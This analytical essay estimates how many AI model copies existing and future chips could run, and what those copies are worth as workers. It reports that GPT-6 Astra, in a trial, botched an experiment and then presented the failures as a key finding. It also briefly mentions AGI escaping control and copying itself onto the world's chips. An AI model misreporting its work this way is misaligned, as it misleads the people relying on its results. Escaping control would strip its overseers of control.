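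*OpenAI details how AI is accelerating its own work* (Kahn, Fortune, 2026) described this as more than three days of research "output" for every human day, but OpenAI had called it effort. An agent that spends eight hours on an approach that doesn't work has logged a full workday of effort and may have produced nothing useful. OpenAI itself expected research to speed up by less than its measures of agent use might suggest.

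The amount of work an agent does in an hour also varies between models. OSWorld 2.0 (Import AI, 2026) tests agents on long computer tasks that involve several programs. According to OpenAI's *GPT‑6 Astra*, that model scored 72.6% at roughly 40 minutes per task, while the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol scored 65.7% at roughly 75 minutes. If the scores are taken as the share of tasks finished, Astra finishes about twice as many per hour. A company that switched to Astra could therefore do the same work in about half as many agent-hours, and a count based on hours would show its AI workforce shrinking by about half.

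### Hard cases

Some tasks are beyond a model no matter how many copies run. For those tasks, the copies are equivalent to no human workers, even if they are equivalent to millions for other tasks. An employer could retrain people to fill a shortage, but OpenAI couldn't reassign Epoch AI's 7 million worker equivalents to jobs its models can't do. The conversion also fails when a model does something no person could do in any amount of time, because there is no human working day to compare it with.

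Most jobs include some tasks that a model can do and some that it can't. Suppose agents can do 30 of the 40 hours of work in a lawyer's week. In a firm of 100 lawyers, they can do the work of at most 75, and the firm could manage with 25 people if it could combine the remaining tasks into full-time jobs. But if those tasks include answering a judge's questions about documents that the agents wrote, someone has to read the documents first, and the firm will need more than 25. Once the agents are doing the work of 75 lawyers, more copies are of no use unless the firm takes on more cases.

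A copy working 50 times as fast as a person would write about 420 tokens a second. It counts as 50 workers during office hours, or 150 over a full day, when measured by thinking speed, but as only 3 over a full day when measured by hours worked. Which figure is more accurate depends on the work. If a proof would take one mathematician ten weeks and each step depends on the one before, the copy could finish it in a single eight-hour day, assuming its tokens are as good as the mathematician's thoughts, but fifty mathematicians probably couldn't. In a meeting, though, the copy would spend nearly all its time waiting for people to speak, while fifty slower copies could attend fifty meetings.

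Work in the physical world involves even longer waits. Suppose a biologist takes an hour to plan an experiment, and the cells then need ten days to grow. A copy 50 times as fast can plan it in 72 seconds, but the cells still need ten days. The copy could use the time to plan more experiments, but each would need its own cells and equipment, and someone to handle them. In AI research, the wait is often for a training run. OpenAI expects that computing power may become a more important limit as other limits ease.

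### How far copies replace workers now

Surveys show that AI has taken over individual tasks more often than whole jobs. In Epoch AI's *One in five workers delegate work to AI*, one in five workers said AI now does all or mostly all of at least one task that they or their team used to give to a colleague or contractor. Analysing data was the most common such task, at 7.1%. Epoch AI's *Half of employed AI users now use it for work* describes a March 2026 survey in which 27% of those who used AI at least as much for work as for personal tasks said it had replaced some of their existing tasks. Converting either result into a number of workers would require knowing how long the tasks took.

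In an October trial, Epoch AI also tested whether six models could do its own staff's work. The 11 tasks included designing graphics and drafting short research articles (Mantell and Stewart 2026, *The Epoch Brief*). *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye 2026) reports that the best two models, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, met 65% of the requirements that a human employee would have to meet.

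This doesn't make either model 65% of an employee. Hong and colleagues point out that the models may have met the easier requirements, and that Epoch AI would have rejected the work or sent it back for revision if a person had submitted it. In one task, GPT-6 Astra had to run a small experiment on other models. It set their token limit so low that 22% of the runs could not return an answer, then presented the failures as a key finding about the models' abilities.

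Epoch AI had removed one task, making a basic chart, because Fable 5.1 usually produced an acceptable chart on the first attempt. Epoch AI now partly automates that step in its daily work. In November, *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) tested those two newer models and four others on Epoch AI's work tasks. None of the six met the standard for an employee.

Results on freelance work have improved much faster. The Remote Labor Index, which Mazeika and colleagues introduced in October 2025, measures how often agents complete real paid projects at least as well as a human professional. The best agent at the time scored 2.5%. In November 2026, Anthropic reported scores of 41.3% for Claude Fable 5.2 and about 21% each for Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra.

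According to a reader's comment on Hong and colleagues' article, the index contains 240 projects in 23 fields. In 45.6% of the early failures, the work was below professional standard, and in another 35.7% it was incomplete or malformed. The higher scores suggest that models have overcome many of these problems. The results may differ from Epoch AI's trial partly because a freelance client has to state what is needed in the brief, while an employee often has to find it out from colleagues and past work.

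The November instalment of OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) covers work inside an AI company. According to EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents’ Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026), OpenAI estimated that in October its agents completed, without human intervention, 46% of tasks that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23% in March. For tasks of four to eight hours, the figure rose from 13% to 35%. Success varied by type of work, from 79% for monitoring training runs to 25% for writing the code that runs finished models.

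These are shares of the tasks that researchers chose to give to agents, so they don't measure what share of all research the agents could do. OpenAI also warned that researchers may have changed which tasks they delegate. If they started delegating harder ones, the agents' ability rose by more than the figures show.

In a survey in the same report, the median researcher said they would give up 40% of their team's headcount, or 30% of its computing power, to keep the agents. This means that a team of six with agents is worth about as much as a team of ten without them. If output is proportional to headcount, the agents add the equivalent of two thirds of a worker for each person who uses them.

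That is far below the 3.1 workers per researcher that the hours conversion gave for August, and converting by tokens gives a higher number still. In October, the median researcher's agents used $2,400 worth of computing a day at list prices. If only a tenth of this paid for output, at the $10 per million tokens that Epoch AI used for GPT-5, the agents wrote 24 million tokens a day. That is equivalent to 100 workers by thinking speed, or 3 to 30 at the rates from the METR tasks. The survey question was hypothetical and the price per token may have been higher, but neither is likely to explain the whole gap. Much of the agents' output probably goes into failed attempts, or into work that researchers would not have paid a person to do.

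### Putting the success rate into the count

Multiplying the number of workers by the success rate corrects for failed attempts but still gives too high a count, because someone has to find out which attempts succeeded.

Suppose a task takes a person h hours, an agent succeeds with probability p, and a person needs c hours to check each result. If a failed attempt is useless, the person then has to do the task from scratch. On average, each task still takes c + (1 − p)h hours of human time, so using the agent saves

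h − c − (1 − p)h = ph − c hours.

Dividing by h shows that an AI worker counted as if every attempt succeeded is really worth p − c/h of a person.

The table applies this to OpenAI's success rates, with an assumed checking time of one sixth of the time a person would need for the task. The task lengths are also assumptions, taken from the middle of OpenAI's range where it gave one.

| Work | Success without help | Task length | Checking time | Hours saved per task | Real value of one nominal worker |
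|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Monitoring training runs | 79% | 3 hours | 0.5 hours | 1.87 | 0.62 |
| Research tasks of 2 to 4 hours | 46% | 3 hours | 0.5 hours | 0.88 | 0.29 |
| Research tasks of 4 to 8 hours | 35% | 6 hours | 1 hour | 1.10 | 0.18 |
| Writing code that runs finished models | 25% | 3 hours | 0.5 hours | 0.25 | 0.08 |

Monitoring has about three times the success rate of writing code, but over seven times the value. If checking the code took more than 45 minutes, rather than 30, using the agent would take more human time than it saved.

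The results improve if people can use part of a failed attempt. *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (Udinmwen, 2026) counts the 75% of coding tasks that agents did not complete alone as failures, but agents may have finished some of them with help. In OpenAI's September report, over half of the successful four-to-eight-hour tasks involved at least one human intervention. If a person can repair a failed attempt in f hours, the saving becomes h − c − (1 − p)f. For two-to-four-hour tasks, a repair time of 1.5 hours raises the value of a nominal worker from 0.29 to 0.56.

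When software can check the agent's work, c is close to zero and the agent can try again if it fails. How much retrying helps depends on why the agent fails. If every task has a 46% chance of success on each attempt, the agent will complete 84% of them within three attempts. If the agent can always do 46% of the tasks and never the rest, further attempts use more tokens without completing any more tasks.

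Unnoticed errors can create more work than the original task. If Epoch AI had accepted GPT-6 Astra's experiment, it would have saved a researcher's time but drawn a false conclusion about the models. Later work that relied on the conclusion might have had to be redone.

Checking also limits how many copies a company can use. Even if failed work can be repaired, each three-hour task takes about 1.3 hours of human time. If OpenAI had deployed the 7 million AI workers in Epoch AI's estimate on tasks like these, about 3 million people would have had to work full time checking and repairing the results.

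The people who check and repair the AI's work would also account for most of the cost. Epoch AI estimated that GPT-5 could do an hour of a software engineer's work for $1 to $10, while the engineer would cost $50 to $100. At those rates, the AI would cost $3 to $30 for a three-hour task, and their time would cost about $65 to $130.

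## How many more copies existing chips could run

When training ends, a new model could also run on chips outside its training cluster. The developer has other chips that are serving customers or running experiments, and other companies have many more. The model's headroom is the number of additional copies that these chips could run.

Existing chips fall into three groups, each containing the one before. The smallest is the training cluster, which gives the minimum number of copies. The next is the operator's fleet, meaning every AI chip that the company running the model owns or rents. The largest is all the AI chips in the world. An operator can fill its own fleet with copies by switching its chips from other work, but to use more chips than that, it needs the consent of their owners, whom it usually has to pay.

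### Headroom and compute overhang

A compute overhang exists when far more hardware is available than a new AI system needs, so that many copies can start work as soon as the software is ready. devrandom applied the term to the chips that trained Llama 3.

An overhang and headroom can each exist without the other. If a developer trained a model on every chip in the world, and each chip could then run 20 copies, the overhang would be enormous, but there would be no headroom because no chips would be left outside the training cluster. If a copy needed a whole training cluster and the developer had ten clusters of that size, there would be headroom for nine more copies, but few people would call ten copies an overhang.

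Some writers also use "overhang" to describe training. If developers stopped enlarging their training runs for a few years while the supply of chips kept growing, one of them could later jump to training a much larger model. Headroom refers only to running a model that already exists.

### Which chips to count

In a 2024 project for a course on AI governance, Stewart Hunter and Taylor estimated how many copies of the first artificial general intelligence (AGI) could run. By AGI they meant a system that can do virtually anything a human professional can, without help. They assumed the available computing power would equal that used for a single training run, and divided it by the amount one copy needs.

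The estimate leaves out chips from elsewhere because a company that built an AGI would face fierce competition for chips and struggle to get many more, while a government would probably keep the system on its own secure machines. It does allow for a doubling if the developer stopped training, assuming that training takes half of its computing, and for a factor of two or three if several projects reached AGI.

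Steven Byrnes, who had also argued for a low estimate of the brain's computing power, replied that the estimate may need to count most of the world's compute. He described several ways AGI could come to run on that much. Someone could steal or leak the weights, after which people everywhere would run them. The system could escape control and copy itself. Rivals could build their own version within months. Or the developer could rent more chips, since no other customer could earn as much from each one. If two companies had AGI and bid against each other for a cloud provider's chips, those chips would run AGI whichever company won.

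Taylor answered that long-term contracts would tie up some of the chips, and that it wasn't obvious how quickly a developer could get more. Another commenter added that the revenue has to come from customers, who need time to decide to buy. Stewart Hunter and Taylor had listed reasons why AI progress might stall at about human level, such as a war that stopped chip production. Byrnes pointed out that this wouldn't prevent anyone from running an existing model on existing chips.

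Anthropic's growth in 2026 gives a rough idea of how fast a company with soaring revenue can get more chips. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) reports that Anthropic's annualised revenue rose from $9 billion to $30 billion in the first quarter. Anthropic spent about $3 billion on compute that quarter, and this was reportedly going to double in the next. By the third quarter, its quarterly compute spending had reached nearly $10 billion, according to Epoch AI's *Our latest work*. Spending had slightly more than tripled in six months, partly because rental prices rose.

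At the end of 2025, Anthropic had about a thirteenth of the world's working AI chips. Tripling its fleet every six months, it would need more than a year to reach all of them, even if prices stayed the same and every owner was willing to rent. So Byrnes is probably right about where the chips would go, and Stewart Hunter and Taylor are right that it would take time. A company that keeps control of its model would start with its own fleet. If the weights leaked, the world's chips would matter almost immediately, but many operators would run the copies and none would command the whole workforce.

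### How many chips are in each ring

Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) estimates the chip fleets of five leading developers at the end of 2025. The figures cover all the chips each developer used for research, training and inference, whether owned or rented. The last column compares these figures with a world total of 16 million H100-equivalents.

| Developer | H100-equivalents | 90% interval | Share of the world's working chips |
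|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 1.74 million | 1.25 to 2.19 million | 11% |
| Google DeepMind | 1.58 million | 1.01 to 2.55 million | 10% |
| Anthropic | 1.19 million | 0.84 to 1.72 million | 7% |
| Meta Superintelligence Labs | 1.00 million | 0.61 to 1.64 million | 6% |
| SpaceXAI (formerly xAI) | 0.62 million | 0.55 to 0.70 million | 4% |

OpenAI's figure is one of the more reliable ones because the company disclosed that its data centres had 1.9 gigawatts of power capacity. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation* (2026) describes how to convert this capacity into a number of chips, using the power each type needs and the mix Nvidia had been selling. A separate calculation from OpenAI's reported cloud bill of $16.3 billion gives a very close figure of 1.64 million.

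The evidence for Anthropic is weaker. It comes mainly from a memo to investors in which OpenAI put Anthropic's capacity at 1.4 gigawatts, about three quarters of its own. Anthropic's reported cloud bill was 42% of OpenAI's, but faster growth late in the year and cheaper chips could explain why this share is lower. For Google and Meta, Epoch AI had to estimate how much of the parent company's hardware goes to its AI lab, and it describes parts of this as guesswork.

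Chip makers had sold about 20 million H100-equivalents by the end of 2025, but they take time to install. About 16 million were working if installation takes one quarter, or about 12 million if it takes two. OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI together had 20% to 30% of the working total, depending on the delay. The five developers in the table together probably had less than half.

No leading developer regularly publishes the size of its training clusters, so it has to be estimated from indirect evidence. Denain and Wu found that final training runs took less than 30% of R&D compute spending at all three developers they studied, and only 9.6% at OpenAI in 2024. In 2025, OpenAI divided its compute about evenly between R&D and inference. If the 2024 share still applied, final training runs took about 5% of the company's total compute spending in 2025.

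The 5% is a share of a year's computing, so it doesn't show that the training cluster held 5% of OpenAI's chips, or about 84,000. A run that lasts 100 days needs 3.65 times as many chips as one that spreads the same computing over a full year. OpenAI's fleet also grew from about 390,000 H100-equivalents to 1.74 million during 2025, so the year's computing came from a smaller fleet than the one it had in December.

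If the fleet grew steadily, it averaged about 900,000 H100-equivalents over the year. Half of that went to R&D, and 9.6% of the R&D half went to final runs. Spread evenly over the year, those runs would have used about 43,000 H100-equivalents at any moment. A single 100-day run with the same total compute would have used 158,000, which is still only 9% of the December fleet.

The largest training run known by mid-2026 implies a cluster of similar size. Epoch AI estimates that xAI used about 5 × 10^26 FLOP to train Grok 4. Doing that much computation in 100 days would take about 175,000 H100s running at a third of their rated 16-bit speed. A reasonable working figure for a leading developer's training cluster at the end of 2025 is therefore 100,000 H100-equivalents, with a range of about 40,000 to 180,000.

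### From chips to copies

To estimate how many copies these chips could run, suppose OpenAI had finished training a model the size of Kimi K2.6 at the end of 2025. Epoch AI's estimate of the world's token supply gives the output of about 3.46 million GB200 and GB300 chips running that model. Each chip is equivalent to about 2.5 H100s, so together they are equivalent to 8.8 million H100s.

With 25,000-token inputs, these chips can generate 6 billion tokens a second, or nearly 700 per H100-equivalent. If each copy generates 35 tokens a second, each H100-equivalent can run about 20 copies. That number rises to 65 with 8,000-token inputs and falls to 1.6 with 128,000-token inputs. In the table, the low end of each ring's range assumes the fewest chips and the longest inputs, and the high end assumes the most chips and the shortest inputs.

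| Ring | H100-equivalents | Copies with 25,000-token inputs | Range |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training cluster | 100,000 | 2 million | 65,000 to 12 million |
| OpenAI's whole fleet | 1.74 million | 34 million | 2 to 140 million |
| The world's working chips | 16 million | 310 million | 19 million to 1 billion |

In this example, the headroom is 32 million copies within OpenAI's own fleet and about 280 million more on everyone else's chips.

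Most of the error comes from the length of the inputs, which changes the result 40-fold. The low end is too low for agents, since servers can reuse most of an agent's earlier text. Model size also matters. Epoch AI thinks Kimi K2.6 is significantly smaller than GPT-5.5, which costs 7.5 times as much per output token. If half of GPT-5.5's price is profit and Kimi sells at cost, as Epoch AI guesses, then GPT-5.5 costs nearly four times as much to run. For a model like GPT-5.5, the numbers of copies in the table would all fall to about a quarter.

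The ratios between the rings are more reliable than the counts. As long as the chips are similar, the length of the inputs and the size of the model change every ring's count by the same factor, so they cancel out of the ratios. OpenAI's fleet could run about 17 times as many copies as its training cluster, with a range from 7 to 55. The world's chips could run about nine times as many as OpenAI's fleet, with a range from 5 to 13.

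The factor of 17 is much larger than the doubling that Stewart Hunter and Taylor allowed for a developer that stops training. They assumed that training runs take half of a developer's computing. But most of the half used for R&D goes to experiments and other research, and a fast-growing company ends the year with far more chips than its average for the year.

Byrnes suggested calculating the outer ring differently, by dividing all the computing power in the world by 10^14 FLOP/s per copy. For 16 million H100-equivalents at their rated 8-bit speed, this gives about 320 million copies. This is close to 310 million only by coincidence, since the two methods share only the number of chips. Byrnes would also have counted home computers. A model like Kimi K2.6 could not run on most of them, because its weights take 500 GB and even a good home graphics card has about 32 GB of memory.

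### What the chips already do

About half of OpenAI's chips were already running models for customers. The company can replace an older model on those chips with a new one. The number of copies of the new model then rises quickly, but the total number of copies at work rises only if the new model needs less computing power per copy. In the example, about 17 million of the 34 million copies would be on chips that customers already use.

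The other half of OpenAI's fleet does R&D. Excluding the training cluster, that half could run another 15 million copies, but only if OpenAI stopped its experiments. Anthropic would have had to give up proportionally more research to fill its fleet with copies. According to Voronoi's *The Costs of AI Companies*, Anthropic spent $4.1 billion on R&D compute and $2.7 billion on inference. If its chips were divided in the same proportion, 60% of its fleet was doing research.

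Outside the leading labs, the owners are mostly very large companies. Epoch AI found that Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle owned 71% of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025. *AI Chip Owners* lists three ways they use it, which are renting chips to other companies, running their own AI labs, and improving their own products, but doesn't say which is largest. OpenAI and Anthropic own very little of the compute they use, so their fleets are already part of the 71%, and adding them to that figure would count the same chips twice.

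Much of the product work is choosing which posts and advertisements people see. Analysts estimated in mid-2025 that this took 50% to 60% of Meta's GPUs. The advertising business it supports brings in over $200 billion a year, so Meta would want a high price for those chips. Other chips outside the leading labs go to smaller developers and to work on open-weight models, image and video generation, biology and robotics.

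Some chips would run a large model badly or not at all. Eight H100s, the usual number in one server, have 640 GB of memory. That is enough to hold Kimi K2.6 with 140 GB left for caches, but Kimi K3's weights take up 1.4 TB and would need three servers. Chips also differ in speed by more than their H100-equivalent ratings. In tests by SemiAnalysis, GB200 racks achieved up to 55 times the performance of H100s, although a GB200 chip counts as only 2.5 H100-equivalents. That result is the most favourable case for the newer chips, but the difference means that the world figure of 310 million copies is probably too high, because more than half of the H100-equivalents in it are not GB200s or GB300s.

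How many more copies a company could run also depends on which chips its software supports. Google's TPUs made up about 3.7 million of the 20 million H100-equivalents sold by the end of 2025. OpenAI runs its models mainly on Nvidia chips, so it would have to adapt its software to use TPUs well. Anthropic would have less to adapt, since it already uses TPUs, Nvidia chips and Amazon's Trainium chips.

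Legal restrictions also limit which chips a developer can use. Epoch AI's *AI chips* reports that about 10% of the AI compute added since 2022 has ended up in China, including chips that China makes itself. An American developer is unlikely to run its best model there. US export rules require licences for some chip rentals to Chinese companies, so a Chinese developer can't count on running many copies of its model in foreign data centres.

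### Spare chips and chips for sale

Spare capacity is what an operator can use without taking chips away from other work. Some of it is in servers with room for more sessions, where running another copy costs very little. Some is available only at certain hours. Anthropic has cut its customers' quotas at busy times and offered them incentives to work at quieter ones, which suggests that it has room for more copies when demand is low. The 4 million or more H100-equivalents that chip makers had sold but data centres had not yet switched on are not spare capacity, because they can't run anything yet.

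Running more copies on existing chips would mostly mean paying to divert capacity from other work. In 2026, Anthropic agreed to rent all of xAI's Colossus 1 data centre, which has about 300,000 H100-equivalents, and part of Colossus 2, for up to $15 billion a year. If the whole sum were for Colossus 1, the price would be $5.70 per H100-equivalent per hour, compared with about $1.30 to $1.60 on long contracts in August 2025. Epoch AI thinks that Anthropic may be paying a large premium.

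At 20 copies per H100-equivalent, Colossus 1 could run 6 million copies of a model like Kimi K2.6, at a cost of at most $2,500 per copy per year. With 128,000-token inputs and no reuse of earlier text, it could run 480,000 copies at about $31,000 each per year. Copies of a larger model, or copies run on older chips, would cost several times more. But a software engineer paid $50 to $100 an hour costs $100,000 to $200,000 a year, so an AI developer whose copies could replace engineers could afford well above the normal rent for chips. This supports Byrnes's view that such a company would outbid other customers.

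As a company rents more chips, the remaining ones become more expensive. The price of GPU time rose by about 30% in the first months of 2026, and Epoch AI considers OpenAI and Anthropic the most likely cause. Some owners have signed multi-year contracts, so a new customer has to wait or pay the current one to give up its contract.

The share of compute outside the leading developers' fleets may also shrink. OpenAI and Anthropic together had 15% to 20% of the world's working AI compute at the end of 2025. In an illustration by Epoch AI, two companies that start with a combined 20% and grow a third faster than the world's stock have about 40% after two and a half years and about 80% after five. A developer with that large a share could start many more copies without anyone else's permission, but there would be little compute left for it to rent from others.

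### Supply against demand

Spare capacity depends on how many copies people already want to run. In May 2026, Epoch AI compared demand with its estimate of supply, which was 500 million to 20 billion tokens a second. At 35 tokens a second for each copy, that would be enough to run 14 million to 570 million copies. The estimate covers only GB200 and GB300 chips, which provide about 40% of the world's AI computing power, but it assumes that all of them are working and none are used for research or training.

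Measured traffic was much smaller. Google said its services were processing 1.2 billion tokens a second. The research firm Exponential View put the total for all providers at 40 quadrillion tokens a quarter, or about 5 billion a second. Both figures probably include the text that models read. If models read eight tokens for each one they write, about 560 million of the 5 billion are output, which is as much as 16 million copies would write. At that ratio, the chips could have produced 36 times as much output.

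Epoch AI also estimated how many tokens people might want if more of them used AI heavily. Meta's 85,000 employees used 60 trillion tokens in one month, which comes to about a million output tokens per person per day. Some of Apple's engineers could reportedly spend up to $300 a day, enough for about 25 million output tokens a day from Kimi K2.6. The world has about 30 million software engineers, and in a 2025 survey 47% of developers used AI every day. If all of those daily users used tokens at Meta's rate or up to Apple's limit, they would need between 200 million and 4 billion tokens a second, which would take 6 million to 114 million copies running around the clock.

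With 25,000-token inputs, the chips could run at 6 billion tokens a second, enough to meet even the top of that range. They could meet only an eighth of that top figure with 128,000-token inputs. Quilici and colleagues report that agents with long contexts now dominate inference traffic, which suggests that supply is closer to the lower figure. But reusing earlier text raises the lower figure considerably, so the real limit for agents probably lies between the two.

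Google's traffic and the worldwide total have both been growing about tenfold a year, while Epoch AI expects the supply of tokens from a model of fixed size to grow 3.4-fold a year. At those rates, the 36-fold margin over measured traffic would disappear in a little over three years. If only half of the chips were available for inference, it would disappear about eight months sooner. The growth in traffic is hard to interpret because nobody outside the companies knows how much of it comes from small models that need far less computing per token.

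Rents are rising and quotas are rationed despite the apparent 36-fold surplus, partly because the leading models are larger than Kimi K2.6 and much of their work involves longer texts than the comparison assumes. The other reason is that many of the chips Epoch AI counted as available to generate tokens are being used for training, experiments and recommendation systems. Their owners could switch them to running copies of a new model, but they would have to give up that work.

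## How new chips and cheaper running add copies over time

The world can run more copies each year because manufacturers supply more and better chips and each copy needs less hardware for the same work. New chips can run any model that fits in their memory, but efficiency gains often apply only to one model or one piece of software. Published growth rates for chips and for efficiency count some of the same improvements, so multiplying them overstates the total growth.

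### More chips and better chips

Epoch AI fitted a trend to chip makers' quarterly sales and found that computing capacity has grown about 3.3-fold a year since 2022, with a 90% interval of 2.7 to 4.1. This average includes an exceptional period in 2023, after the release of ChatGPT and GPT-4, when the capacity that chip makers added each quarter was growing about sixfold a year. Josh You estimates in *New global AI computing capacity is doubling every 9 months* that the rate since 2024 has been about 2.5-fold, which is a better guide to current growth. Growth may have slowed further, but Epoch AI says the evidence isn't statistically significant and may only reflect a lull before Nvidia's new Rubin chips.

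Better chips account for roughly half of the growth in AI computing power. *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025) finds that the largest AI computers became 2.5 times as powerful each year, with 1.6 times as many chips and 1.6 times the performance per chip. The paper covers machines up to xAI's Colossus, which had 200,000 chips in 2024. The split between more chips and better chips varies from quarter to quarter. Broadcom shipped about 65% more of Google's TPU chips in the third quarter of 2026 than in the second, but Epoch AI estimates that their total computing power doubled because the newer chips were more powerful. The third-quarter shipments came to 2 million H100-equivalents, compared with about 0.8 million a year earlier.

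H100-equivalents measure arithmetic speed, so they don't reflect improvements in memory. Nvidia's GB200 and GB300 both count as about 2.5 H100-equivalents, but the GB300 has 50% more memory. SemiAnalysis found that, in the most favourable case, a rack of GB300s could produce 2.83 times as much output as a rack of GB200s when running DeepSeek V4 Pro.

Li's Inference Performance Index, which Epoch AI published in November 2026, is meant to correct this by accounting for memory and communication between chips. *AI inference capacity grew 4.6× in one year* combined Li's index with chip sales and found that capacity for running agents grew 4.6-fold, while 8-bit arithmetic capacity grew 2.6-fold. Agent capacity per unit of arithmetic capacity therefore grew about 1.8-fold over the year.

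Epoch AI found that the total memory bandwidth of chips shipped each quarter also grew, by a factor of 4 to 4.5 a year. It calculated the total by multiplying the number of chips of each type by that type's bandwidth.

### Less hardware for the same work

A developer can reduce the hardware each copy needs by training a smaller model to the same ability, often through distillation, or by storing the weights less precisely. Going from 16 bits per weight to 4 shrinks a trillion-parameter model from 2 TB to 500 GB, which frees 1.5 TB of memory for caches. Developers can't keep reducing precision for long, since only 4 bits per weight remain.

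Better serving software can add as much capacity as a new generation of chips. doubleAI's *GB300 speed on B200 hardware* (2026) describes running DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash on Nvidia's B200s with Maxwell, the company's optimisation system. Peak output was three times that of the same chips running vLLM, and higher than any comparable published result for the newer GB300. With over a hundred sessions running, each user got answers about twice as fast. These results come from the company's test of its own product.

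Such gains come irregularly. SemiAnalysis' *DeepSeek V4 Pro on AgentX* reports that an AMD chip matched the B200 on performance per dollar, but new work on vLLM changed the ranking within a week.

Prices give a broader measure of efficiency. Epoch AI's *Economic impact of AI* summarises a September 2026 study by Luke Emberson and David Roodman, who tracked the cost of reaching a fixed level of performance on five benchmarks in mathematics, science and games of skill. Since 2023 that cost has fallen by about 47% a quarter, or 13-fold a year. *The Price of Progress* (2025) estimated that it fell five- to tenfold a year for leading models.

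### Why the rates overlap

If the capacity for running agents grows 4.6-fold in a year and the price of a fixed level of performance falls 13-fold, it is tempting to conclude that the world can run 60 times as many equally able copies. But the price of a task has three parts:

price = hardware time per task × cost of hardware time × seller's markup

The same chips can do more work only if each task takes less hardware time. *The Price of Progress* attributes falling prices to competition, better hardware and better algorithms. Competition can lower prices without freeing any chips, and the growth in capacity already includes the gains from better hardware.

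*Compute Forecast* (Dean, 2025) projected that the cost of owning one H100-equivalent would fall from $25,000 in 2025 to $20,000 in 2026, a factor of 1.25. If each H100-equivalent also has 1.8 times as much capacity for agents, the cost of a unit of that capacity falls 2.2-fold. If sellers also cut their markup by a third, a factor of 1.5, hardware costs and markups together explain a 3.3-fold fall in price. The remaining 3.9-fold fall comes from using less hardware time per task.

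The amount of work at the same level would therefore grow about 18-fold in a year (4.6 × 3.9), or about 27-fold if markups didn't change. Nobody outside the companies knows the markups well enough to choose between these figures, but both are far below 60-fold.

Even the 18-fold growth is in tasks, not copies. If a new model needs a third as many tokens to solve a problem, each copy solves three times as many problems in the same time. The price of solving each problem falls, but the number of copies the chips can run stays the same.

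### Fewer copies of better models

Operators can use the savings to run a larger model instead of more copies of a model with last year's abilities. If a developer's arithmetic capacity grows 2.6-fold in a year and it uses the same share for training, it can train its next model with 2.6 times as much compute. Under the Chinchilla rule, that model would have 1.6 times as many active parameters. If each copy needs 1.6 times as much hardware, a 4.6-fold increase in inference capacity supports only 2.9 times as many copies.

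| What the operator keeps the same | Growth after one year | Growth after two years |
|---|---|---|
| The level of ability, using the cheapest model that reaches it | 18-fold (in tasks) | about 320-fold (in tasks) |
| The size of the model | 4.6-fold | 21-fold |
| The share of compute spent on training, with the model growing under the Chinchilla rule | 2.9-fold | 8-fold |

The choice depends on what customers will pay for. A model that can do a task no other model can may command a high price, while several companies can usually compete to supply last year's abilities. But developers don't always choose the larger model. OpenAI built GPT-5 on a smaller base than GPT-4.5, and reinforcement learning lets developers spend more on training without adding parameters. The number of frontier copies could therefore grow at a rate closer to 4.6-fold a year than to 2.9-fold.

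Longer inputs can also use up new capacity. In SemiAnalysis's runs of DeepSeek V4 models on recorded coding sessions, half the requests had more than 88,000 tokens of input, and one in a hundred had more than 675,000. An operator that buys chips with more memory may use the extra memory to keep more of a project in each agent's context rather than to run more agents.

### Epoch AI's forecast of the agent population

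In October 2026, Epoch AI's *Hundreds of millions of AI agents are coming* (Li and Bye, 2026) estimated how many agents could run on the AI chips shipped from 2025 to the end of 2027, counting each continuously running session as one agent. Memory limits how many chips manufacturers can make, so Li and Bye start from projected shipments of high-bandwidth memory, calculate how many GB300-equivalents that memory could supply, and multiply by the number of agents each one can run.

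Today's most capable models could run as 33 to 171 million agents. The figure for DeepSeek V4 Pro is about 1.9 billion, which Elliot Stewart describes as the upper bound in the October 8 issue of *The Epoch Brief*. Because the agents would run day and night, Li and Bye compare the most capable models' working hours to those of 140 to 700 million full-time employees. By comparison, the United States has about 100 million knowledge workers.

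In NVIDIA's test, a GB300 served 57.5 agents running DeepSeek V4 Pro. At that rate, 1.9 billion agents would need about 33 million GB300s, or 83 million H100-equivalents. The frontier range would then be one to five agents per GB300, which is consistent with the one to three that testers measured for Kimi K3.

The number of agents depends heavily on the test used. The vLLM team measured 21 sessions per GB300, and at that rate the same 33 million chips could run 700 million agents instead of 1.9 billion.

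The forecast leaves out chips sold before 2025, but these will be a small part of the total by the end of 2027. It also counts every chip as running agents, although developers will need many of the chips for training and experiments.

### The AI 2027 forecast

Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues (2025), in *AI 2027*, describe a scenario in which AI systems take over AI research and become superintelligent by the end of 2027. Dean wrote the forecast of computing power behind it, which reaches its number of copies in four steps:

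1. The world has 100 million H100-equivalents by December 2027.
2. The leading AI company uses 15% to 20% of them.
3. It gives 6% of its share, or 0.9 to 1.2 million H100-equivalents, to copies doing AI research.
4. These run about 1 million copies, each thinking at 50 times human speed, or 500 words a second.

The company uses most of the rest for other things, including about 35% for experiments that the copies design and 20% for generating training data. If it used its whole fleet to run copies in the same way, it could run nearly 17 million instead of 1 million.

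The table converts both forecasts into tokens so they can be compared. The conversion uses the estimate of 83 million H100-equivalents and an assumed speed of 25 tokens a second for Epoch AI's agents, which is between the two published minimum speeds for NVIDIA's test.

| Forecast | H100-equivalents | Copies | Tokens per second for each copy | Tokens per second in total | Tokens per second per H100-equivalent |
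|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI, frontier models | 83 million | 33 to 171 million | 25 | 0.8 to 4.3 billion | 10 to 52 |
| Epoch AI, DeepSeek V4 Pro | 83 million | 1.9 billion | 25 | 48 billion | 570 |
| AI 2027 | 0.9 to 1.2 million | 1 million | 667 | 0.67 billion | 560 to 740 |

Epoch AI's figure of 1.9 billion agents and AI 2027's figure of 1 million copies are based on almost the same output per chip. The whole 1,900-fold gap comes from AI 2027's copies together using about a seventieth to a ninetieth of the hardware and each writing 27 times as fast.

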